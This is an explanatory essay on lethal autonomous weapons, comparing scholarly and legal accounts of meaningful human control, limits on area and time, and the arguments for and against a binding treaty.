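# Human control over lethal autonomous weapons, and whether technical safeguards can replace it

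## What autonomous weapons are and where people stand in the decision to attack

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without anyone deciding on each engagement. To engage a target is to use force against it. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how these tasks are divided between person and machine, whatever technology it uses. A landmine is a crude example, since whoever steps on it sets it off. Another example is a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than its crew could pick them out. Autonomous weapons are fairly old, but they are now in dispute, in large part because artificial intelligence lets them search for more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

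States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. They disagree about how much control people must keep over each attack, and a related dispute is whether limits built into the machine could replace that control. The debate reached the AI industry in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, declined to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. This escalated a quarrel with the US Department of Defense, as Villar recounts in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026).

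The main documents define autonomous weapons in much the same way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses nearly the same definition, though it exempts mines. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), adds "identify" to "select and engage".

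Many automated systems fall outside the definition. A drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it flies itself to a waypoint, and neither is a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has picked. The Bullfrog, a counter-drone system that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). It is an autonomous weapon if the software also picks which drone to shoot and fires, but not if a marine picks the drone.

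### One attack, from activation to strike

An attack involves finding an object, tracking it, identifying it, choosing it over others, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in. Soldiers call these steps the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain". CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, explains both terms in its account of how the US military came to automate every step.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an early example, Israel's Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar transmitters. Suppose a commander wants to open a gap in the enemy's air defences. Intelligence reports place several mobile radars in a valley, and yesterday's photographs show no civilians there. The commander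 chooses the munition, sets a search area and a two-hour limit, and loads a target profile, which is a general description that the sensors can check, such as the signal this type of radar emits. The commander then orders the launch.

Forty minutes later the munition's sensor picks up a signal. The software matches it to the profile and steers the munition into the source. The commander had decided that something matching the profile would be destroyed somewhere in the valley within two hours, but the munition's sensor and software determined which radar was hit, and exactly when and where. If a family had parked a truck beside that radar in the meantime, nothing in the profile would have accounted for it, and the commander would not have known. The ICRC bases its whole analysis on the point that users of such weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a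 strike, or exactly when and where.

With a remotely piloted drone, the gap between the human decision and the attack is much smaller. The pilot may be on another continent, but watches a video feed, picks out a particular vehicle and fires at it. Software may fly the aircraft and steer the missile through its last seconds. The pilot can still be wrong about who is in the vehicle, but has decided to attack that vehicle at that moment.

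A ship's close-in defence gun lies somewhere between the two. The US Navy has deployed one, a large Gatling gun called the Phalanx, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but when more missiles come in than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) notes that the gun has protected ships in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles in recent years. In automatic mode the sailor does not select each missile, so the gun is an autonomous weapon, like the loitering munition. Yet the sailor knows much more than the commander in the valley did about what the weapon will hit. The target will be close to the ship and almost certainly flying towards it, and the gun will hit it within the next few minutes. The sailor can also switch the mode off. Most autonomous weapons in use today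 resemble the gun in this respect. The ICRC finds that militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. It worries that militaries are starting to relax these practices.

American policy distinguishes the drone from the munition by how specific the operator's choice was. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A munition that searches for a type of radar is therefore autonomous. The distinction can become unclear during a mission. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted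 twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, the directive does not make clear whether anyone has selected those targets. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses simpler terms. A person is "in the loop" when they must approve each attack, "on the loop" when they watch and can stop the weapon, and "out of the loop" when no one can step in between activation and attack. The drone pilot is in the loop, and the sailor beside the automatic gun is on the loop. The commander who launched the munition is out of the loop, unless a radio link allows someone to call the munition back. These terms only roughly match official categories. The US Congressional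 Research Service treats "full autonomy" as another name for "out of the loop", whereas the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons also includes those that an operator can override.

The labels describe how people use a weapon more than the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But an operator must make the final decision before the Altius attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The drone can already operate with less human control than this procedure requires, so a change in procedure could change which label applies.

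Labels such as "out of the loop" are also a poor guide to how good the control is. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would drop them because they suggest continuous oversight of each shot, which even conventional weapons lack. A pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at a distant aircraft relies on a seeker to find it, but people don't usually describe that pilot as out of the loop. Holland Michel (2026), on the other side of the argument, objects in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that a person can have every means of control, including a kill switch, without ever exercising judgement.

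Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that an operator may respond differently to a screen showing a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy than to one stressing the 5 per cent chance that it is not. Trabucco adds that supervision fails both when events move too fast for the operator and when hours of inactivity wear down attention. An officer who approves a strike after ten seconds with a blurred image is in the loop. That officer does not obviously have better control than a commander who is out of the loop, having launched a weapon that nobody can recall, but who first spent a day establishing that the stretch of sea held only warships.

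### Decision-support systems and language models

Much military AI does not fire weapons. A decision-support system, for example, is software that proposes targets or actions to people who formally make the decision. The ICRC lists these systems as a separate concern from autonomous weapons. In the valley, such a system might have searched satellite images and intercepted signals and given the commander a list of twelve probable radar sites. An officer would then have chosen sites from the list, and a crew would have attacked each chosen site with a suitable weapon.

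In principle the boundary is clear, because a person must authorise the proposed strike. But an officer who approves all twelve sites without looking at them adds little beyond a signature, and Villar's criticism of Anthropic's refusal builds on this problem. Drawing the line only at unsupervised weapons seems to imply that the mere presence of an authorising human is the central safeguard.

A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind Claude or ChatGPT, could be used for decision support or as part of an autonomous weapon. Decision support is the more natural use, where the model might summarise intelligence reports, check a target list against a list of hospitals or draft several plans for a commander. It would become part of an autonomous weapon if other software passed its choice of target straight to a drone, or if it divided targets among a swarm without anyone having to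 approve. The same model could serve both uses, and the difference is whether a person has to act before its output leads to an attack.

Some planned uses are hard to classify. The company Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and execute multi-step actions alongside human staff. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall among the Pentagon's categories. CSIS considers treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

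### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, and it binds people, whatever weapon they use. Three of its duties come up constantly in this debate, and the ICRC works through each with hypothetical cases. The ICRC is also campaigning for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and some states would read these duties less strictly than it does.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. If enemy soldiers are using ordinary utility trucks, those trucks are lawful targets while the soldiers use them, and an army might send a weapon programmed to recognise their shape. But the weapon could also attack civilians fleeing the area in similar trucks, because they would match the same profile. A weapon that identifies a particular class of enemy submarine by its sound carries less of this risk, since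 merchant ships sound different and the submarine remains a military objective whoever is aboard.

Under the duty of proportionality, an attacker may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In the example of the loitering munitions and the radars, the attacker may judge the value of destroying each radar in light of the whole operation against the air-defence system, so even a minor radar can have some military value. But one radar may stand in an empty field and an identical one beside a block of flats, where the expected civilian harm is far greater. The commander has to weigh that harm before knowing which one the munition will find.

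An attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing the less harmful weapon and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a commander has two munitions that could destroy a radar, but only one has a link that lets an operator abort the strike, this duty may require the commander to use that one. According to the ICRC, a self-deactivation mechanism or a better sensor does not by itself fulfil the duty.

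The user of an autonomous weapon has to make all three judgements early. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when the weapon is activated, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ on when an attack begins.

### One wrongful strike and three ways to prevent it

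Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute opens with an imagined strike. A Reaper drone equipped with AI detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to fire. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left and no answer, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco leaves open whether they were in the vehicle or near it, so the drone may have misidentified the target or underestimated the harm to people nearby.

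A human supervisor is a person who must approve an attack or who can stop it. This strike had a supervisor, but the operator ran out of time and the system treated the lack of a response as permission. Given a few minutes, the operator might have consulted another source, noticed the six people and refused. But a supervisor prevents only the strikes he or she recognises as wrong, and the operator might have seen the same picture as the software and agreed with it.

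A use restriction is a rule in a law, policy or contract that forbids certain uses of a system, even if the system is technically capable of them. It takes effect before launch, so nobody has to react within fifteen seconds. The treaty the ICRC wants would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. An AI supplier can also impose a restriction by contract. Whether a restriction prevents deaths depends heavily on its wording. In Trabucco's story, a planner had authorised autonomous strikes in remote areas, and the vehicle was still in one when the drone fired, so the six people could have died even if everyone had followed that rule. A stricter rule against autonomous strikes anywhere near houses would have prevented the deaths if the planner and the crew had obeyed it.

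A technical safeguard, or guardrail, is a limit built into a weapon, an AI model or its deployment that blocks or stops an action. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a similar limit for weapons that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. They must break it off or get further input from an operator. For the Reaper, engineers might have programmed a map boundary that blocks fire into residential areas, but it would have failed here because the vehicle was one second short of the boundary. A wider boundary would have stopped this shot, but also some lawful ones. Software that holds fire when it detects civilians would have depended on the same sensors that had just missed six of them. The simplest safeguard is a lock that releases the missile only when an operator approves. With that lock, the fifteen seconds would have run out without a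 shot, and the vehicle would have driven in among the houses. But the lock would have released the missile if a hurried operator, looking at the same screen, had pressed the button.

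## What meaningful human control requires: the main accounts

Even if a weapon is locked until an operator gives a command, the operator may not understand the attack. People who want more than a button-press usually call for "meaningful human control". Diplomats, officers and campaigners have used the phrase for over a decade without agreeing on what it requires, and the most developed accounts of it differ on which weapons they would permit.

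### Where the phrase came from

"Meaningful human control" became a political demand with *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group Article 36 examined its own government's policy. A junior defence minister had promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had called letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors a small technical step, and had judged it entirely legal provided the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 observed that someone always sets some parameters for a mission, but considered this insufficient and wanted human control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target area, why an object had been identified as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person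 would have to start the attack by a positive act, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate, though they cite an earlier use of the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2001–02 piece on robotic warfare.

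The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the phrase win support. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that governments and publics could use the phrase without technical knowledge and without predicting where robotics was heading. Delegates could endorse it whether they thought control meant an operator making every critical decision or thought careful design and reliable functioning were enough.

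The phrase also let states avoid an argument about definitions. Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The American definition included missile-defence guns that hardly anyone objects to. Discussing how much control people should have over weapons in general looked easier than agreeing on which weapons were autonomous, and states that would not support a ban could still take part.

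### What the commander must know and do

The fullest list of conditions from the campaigning side comes from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to the UN talks. Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes was managing partner of Article 36. They start from two points that they expect most people to accept. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding why, does not control anything in a substantive sense. They then ask what gives people control over a technology in general, and arrive at these conditions:

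- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, it fails without causing a catastrophe, and its users can find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the way the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
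- Identifiable people answer for what happens, and know beforehand that they will.

Engineers alone cannot make a weapon predictable, since a munition that behaves as expected over open sea may behave unexpectedly in a town. Roff and Moyes accept that some systems will act faster than people can, and they allow another system or process to intervene instead, so a timer that shuts the weapon down might meet their conditions.

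Roff and Moyes require a fresh human order before a weapon moves from one attack to the next. They place control at the tactical level, where someone has to judge a particular attack, so a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. A munition that strikes several tanks in one known formation could meet this requirement, but one that spends a day searching a province could not. Cases in between are unclear because the law does not fix how long a single attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. Roff and Moyes say that setting these limits will be a political choice.

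In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) looked at how people control weapons already in use and identified three components that the acceptable cases share. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have had proper training.

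These conditions are easier to meet than those the International Committee for Robot Arms Control listed in 2014, which called for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have lacked perfect, real-time awareness of their targets since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be recalled either. On their account, a pilot who fires at a distant aircraft is in control even when relying entirely on sensors. A missile that can't be recalled also meets their conditions if its operator understands how it will behave. So do the supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries have.

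Their example of failure is a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They also worry that an autonomous weapon that is lawful when it works properly could attack many wrong targets because of a single fault.

The weakness of a standard based on existing practice is that existing practice will always meet it. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current habits should shape future expectations, given that people's control over existing weapons is already limited. Horowitz and Scharre answer that a standard almost nobody has ever met in war cannot show what is new about autonomy. That is a good reply to the demand for full awareness, but it does not settle how much information is enough when software chooses the target. Current practice in such cases consists mostly of guns shooting at incoming missiles, so it gives little guidance.

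### What the machine must respond to, and who must answer for it

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action when the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone in the grip of a phobia or a powerful drug may cause harm with their own hands and still not meet these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two conditions into ones that engineers could design for.

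The first condition, "tracking", requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If there were children at the target, the system would detect them and the attack would change accordingly, and if there were none, it would not report any. Getting the right answer is not enough. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A targeting system with a similar defect might do well in trials but would still fail the condition.

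Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, restates the other condition, "tracing", as a demand that at least one person understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person need not be the one present at the end. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink. Tracing also rules out scapegoats. Kozlovski notes that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible party could not have satisfied the condition. The responsible person needs suitable training and a system that lets them act on their responsibility.

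Neither condition requires an operator to approve attacks. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, so a weapon with nobody in the loop could be under meaningful human control. Having an operator may also not be enough, if that person lacks the information or the options to influence what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve a bad cause.

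Kozlovski points out that reasons do not always single out one best action, and that this account leaves unclear what a system that tracks them should do when they don't. Proportionality seems to be such a case. Article 36 had already argued that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive relative to military advantage, and that the law leaves the moral judgement to individuals. If two conscientious officers with the same facts could reach different decisions, a machine cannot qualify simply by reaching the correct one.

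Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, give the operator more weight in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argue that people must fill three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents disasters that engineered safeguards miss, such as those that might follow when an image classifier mistakes a school bus for an ostrich. As an "accountability attractor", a person has enough control for a criminal court to hold them responsible if the attack is a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", a person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, including the lives of enemy soldiers.

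They doubt that one amount of control suits every weapon, so they propose rules of the form "if the weapon is used like this, then people must keep this much control". The "if" part covers the mission (attack or defence, planned targets or targets of opportunity, people or objects), the surroundings (above all, whether civilians are there) and the weapon's abilities. Loitering, learning and swarming all count in favour of stricter control, because they make behaviour harder to predict. The "then" part picks one of five levels, adapted from a scheme by Noel Sharkey:

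1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks according to the mission's goals, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception. Level 3 might be enough for a fixed target that people chose during planning, or in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. Level 4 is for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini would have accepted a veto alone for defending occupied sites and vehicles, but by 2021 they accepted it only for weapons whose sole function is to defend against objects.

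Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the operator in effect chooses the target. A salvo at a specific line of tanks would qualify, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Britain's Brimstone missile would not qualify in the mode where it searches a "kill box" for targets. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, since otherwise the missile is wasted, but they think the missile still makes the choice. They point out that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan excluded this mode, and that the Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that people could pick its targets with a laser.

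### Control at each attack, or earlier

These accounts differ most over when people must exercise control, and part of the difficulty is specifying what they must control. UNIDIR listed three possibilities: the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack. Article 36 has always meant control over the attack. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies the term "meaningful human control" to selecting and engaging targets.

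Even in ordinary combat, the decisive moment can be hard to identify. In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander sends a squad into a building, and a soldier inside has a fraction of a second to decide whether someone is a combatant. Each of them exercises some control, and Horowitz and Scharre leave open which level the standard should apply to.

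The Dutch government argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the operation, an approach known as the "wider loop". This has some appeal because when a pilot bombs a target that officers and lawyers have already approved, most of the judgement took place before takeoff, probably under better conditions than a cockpit offers. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that the approach can work for targets that planners know about and can locate, but they consider it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity. Once the weapon is searching by itself among civilians, the state still owes them a duty of care, but none of its agents can fulfil it.

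*Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (Article 36, 2016) makes a different argument, based on the structure of the law. The rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. A machine does not apply these rules, however good its sensors are. It might match heat patterns, and a commander who expects it to do so judges whether the attack is lawful. That judgement has to concern a particular attack. If commanders with autonomous weapons start to treat a week of operations across a region as one attack, they could find it proportionate overall even though it includes strikes that would be unlawful on their own.

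This argument leaves some room for human control exercised before the weapon selects a target. When a commander launches a munition into a small area for a few minutes, the decision may still concern a single attack on objects the commander knows about. This becomes less true as the area and duration increase, so the dispute is largely about how large an area and how long a period one human judgement can cover.

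### How limits on area and time work as control

An invented example shows why these limits matter. Suppose a munition hunts for truck-mounted rocket launchers and sometimes mistakes an ordinary truck for one. The number of wrongful attacks to expect from a launch is roughly:

expected wrongful attacks = lookalike objects met per hour × hours × chance of misidentification

On a busy road the munition meets 5 lookalike trucks an hour. It searches for 4 hours and has a 2 per cent chance of misidentifying each truck, which gives 5 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.4, or two wrongful attacks for every five launches. If the commander sends it to a quiet road, where it meets 1 truck an hour, and limits it to half an hour, the result is 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or one in a hundred launches. (The figure of 0.4 assumes that the weapon can strike repeatedly. With a single warhead, the chance of a wrongful strike over the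 four hours is about one in three if the munition meets no real launcher first.)

The commander has cut the expected number of wrongful attacks by a factor of forty without changing the software. To do as well on the busy road for four hours, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Article 36 likewise argues, without numbers, that in any given environment a larger area and a longer duration reduce predictability and therefore control. The environment also matters, because a commander may know more about what is in a large stretch of sea than in a small patch of land.

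UNIDIR cites two precedents for such limits: a 1907 Hague Convention that limits how long unanchored sea mines may stay active, and a later protocol with a similar rule for mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Recent UN drafts also include limits on area and duration. But UNIDIR asks whether users would just reactivate a weapon each time its limit ran out. In the example, eight consecutive half-hour launches on the quiet road add up to four hours and 0.08 expected wrongful attacks. Human control then depends on whether a person checks the road again before each launch or a program resets the time limit.

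The formula also treats the error rate as constant, but it may vary. If the software misreads one common kind of load, every truck carrying it is in danger, and several could be wrongly attacked in one afternoon on a road beside a depot.

More importantly, the calculation counts only mistaken identity. If the munition destroys a real launcher beside a block of flats and kills thirty people, that does not count as an error, although the attack may well have been disproportionate. An attack on a launcher whose crew has climbed out and is trying to surrender is not counted either, unless the weapon can recognise surrender. A ceasefire may also begin ten minutes after launch, or the commander may learn that the launchers have changed hands. A half-hour limit makes such changes less likely than a four-hour limit does, but it does not give anyone a way to respond to them.

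### One munition under the four accounts

The same munition can show where the accounts differ. Suppose it has one warhead and the launchers it targets have crews. It has passed realistic tests, and the commander has trained with it and has an hour-old reconnaissance report. It might search the busy road for four hours with no radio link, search the quiet road for half an hour with no link, or search the busy road for four hours while an operator watches its video and can veto a strike. None of these writers discusses this exact case, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their conditions to it.

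| Account | Busy road, four hours, no link | Quiet road, half an hour, no link | Busy road, four hours, with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Fails, because the information goes stale and nobody can intervene | Probably passes, if the area is small enough for one attack | Doubtful, because someone can intervene but nobody has to judge the particular strike |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Doubtful, because the commander may know too little to ensure that the strike is lawful | Passes | Probably passes |
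| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails, unless the software responds to civilians, surrender and other relevant facts | May pass, if the commander's choice of road and time already takes account of those facts | Depends on whether the operator can recognise those facts and act on them |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails, unless the limits are tight enough to make the choice of target the operator's | Fails, because a veto is enough only for defence against objects |

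The accounts disagree most sharply about the veto. Horowitz and Scharre think it adds a protection that many accepted weapons lack. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect it to achieve little in an attack on people, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. They think this bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made.

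The accounts also differ on how much better software would help. If engineers reduced the error rate to 0.05 per cent, the four-hour search would be easier to defend under Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, since the commander could be more confident that the strike would be lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask which features the software had learned to recognise. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object, because they require a moral agent to decide whether people die, however rarely the machine is wrong.

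### Agreement on the phrase and disagreement on its content

The legal scholar Crootof (2016) anticipated this kind of divergence among governments in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, which imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires an informed person to approve each action. State Y is satisfied if an operator can watch and veto. State Z thinks that programming the weapon is enough, a view that an American delegate reportedly implied at the UN talks in 2014. All three could vote for the same text and still build different weapons. More detailed conditions would not necessarily help, because states could then argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training".

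Article 36 answers the general charge of vagueness by arguing that any other adjective, such as "appropriate" or "effective", would be just as vague until states said what form of control they meant. The word "meaningful" is a placeholder for a standard that states still have to define. Crootof's view is more favourable to the phrase than the objection suggests. International lawyers already work with imprecise rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering". Such rules exclude extreme cases at once, and state practice can gradually settle some of the rest. This is a fair defence of using the phrase to begin negotiations, but a weaker defence of a treaty that contains nothing more specific, since State Z could sign such a treaty without changing anything.

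Crootof therefore argues that any interpretation of "meaningful human control" must first satisfy the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and should not put soldiers or civilians at greater risk for the sake of more control. If a precision-guided munition would kill fewer bystanders than a bomber with a pilot aboard, the commander should be free to use the munition. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept much of this, but they ground human control in duties, including respect for the dignity of the people under attack, that would still apply if the machine's record turned out to be better. Measuring error rates cannot settle the moral question of whether control is valuable only because it prevents harm or also for its own sake.

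Crootof also doubts that meaningful control would secure accountability, one of the main reasons people give for wanting it. International criminal law generally punishes wilful acts. In the half-hour search of the quiet road, a trained commander with good information uses a tested weapon within tight limits, and about one launch in a hundred still ends in a wrongful strike. Investigators could name the person who was in control, but on Crootof's reading of the law nobody would have committed a crime. Crootof would have states pay compensation under a new system of "war torts". Amoroso and Tamburrini reply to such proposals that compensation cannot replace criminal law, because it repairs damage without condemning the wrong. They would require enough control that a court could fairly convict someone when a weapon does what would be a war crime if a person did it. For the commander on the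 quiet road, that would probably mean not launching the munition until someone had picked out the launcher.

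## The case for a binding treaty, and the text states have agreed so far

No definition of meaningful human control binds anyone until states write it into law. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots (a coalition of campaign groups) want states to do this in a binding treaty, as do Austria, Brazil, Mexico and a growing number of other governments. They have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

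The law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and hardly anyone at the UN denies it. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to show that the existing duties are incomplete. Their main arguments concern legal judgement, responsibility and dignity, but the arguments do not all support the same treaty.

### Whether a machine can make a legal judgement

Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could not read the subtle behaviour that shows whether an attack is necessary, weigh proportionality, or talk to a person to defuse a situation. If someone in a bulky coat approaches a checkpoint at dusk, a soldier can shout, watch the reaction and notice that the person is carrying a child under the coat.

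This argument depends partly on the current limits of machines, and software may come to read behaviour better than a tired nineteen-year-old soldier does. A more durable version rests on the law itself. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, affirms that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A program may correctly predict that an attack will kill four civilians, but that does not settle whether four deaths would be excessive. On this view, a commander who leaves that judgement to software fails in a duty, even if the software's answer is a good one.

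The best objection is that the duties bind people, but people need not carry out each step themselves. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. The rule does not specify that a person must see the target. Commanders already rely on radar and signals analysis to check targets, and if software distinguished tanks from buses more reliably than any crew could, the duty of precaution would count in favour of using it. In a working paper, Sari (2026) examines what verification requires when the weapon selects the target.

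Identifying an object is different from deciding how much harm is acceptable, though, and a commander can make that decision in advance only for situations he or she foresees. A commander who sends a munition to attack radars in an empty valley has not weighed the lives of a family that parks there an hour later. So the argument shows that someone must restrict the weapon's targets, area and time enough for a single judgement to cover every situation it might encounter, not that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Supporters of a treaty want those restrictions written down, and opponents reply that existing duties already imply them.

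### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about responsibility in a 2007 article, also called *Killer Robots*. He holds that people can fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose a weapon that learns from experience bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, and the more it has learned, the less its behaviour follows from what they wrote. The officer who sent it did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

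Sparrow compares lethal autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for anyone to control them fully but are not fit to bear the blame themselves. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for what it does. Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave UN delegates a shorter version of this argument in March, saying that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

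Critics reply that the officer is responsible for the deaths whether or not the weapon's behavior was foreseeable. If the officer could roughly foresee how it would behave, the same responsibility applies as with any other weapon. If not, the officer was reckless to launch it.

This reply works for most cases, but not for the careful commander on the quiet road, whose tested munition goes wrong about once in a hundred launches even though nobody has been reckless. Yet human crews also kill the wrong people through honest mistakes, and criminal law seldom punishes anyone for those either. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), written in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, treats gaps in accountability for mistaken targeting as inevitable. Autonomy mostly makes this problem worse rather than creating a new one. One fault can recur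 in every copy of the software, and the decisions behind it are spread over engineers, testers, buyers and officers, who each did a small part competently.

The expert group's draft states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This means people cannot excuse themselves by blaming the weapon, but it doesn't identify who is responsible. The dilemma over who is responsible helps the case for a treaty, perhaps more than intended, because anyone who considers it reckless to launch an unpredictable weapon has a reason to accept a rule against launching one.

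### Killing by algorithm

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may justly be killed unless a human being has considered the reasons for killing them. He draws on the idea of due process. A court that fed the evidence into a formula might convict the right people, but it would still deny them a hearing before somebody who understands what a conviction is. Similarly, a weapon that fires when sensor data match a profile cannot understand what a life is, and no human has considered the reasons for killing the person it targets.

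But most people who die in war get no such consideration now. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and never learn who was there. Heller adds that critics tend to compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and feels no hatred. Being shot by an enraged soldier is not obviously more dignified than being shot by a program. If an autonomous weapon would kill eight bystanders where a crew would kill ten, anyone who rejects it on grounds of dignity has to explain why dignity justifies two more deaths.

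A defender of the argument can reply that shells fall where somebody decided that people could be killed, whereas a weapon that searches for people by description makes everyone in its area a potential target. The difference is real, but it shrinks as the area gets smaller, and it does not answer the question about the two lives. Only people who think some ways of killing are wrong, however many lives they save, will accept that loss.

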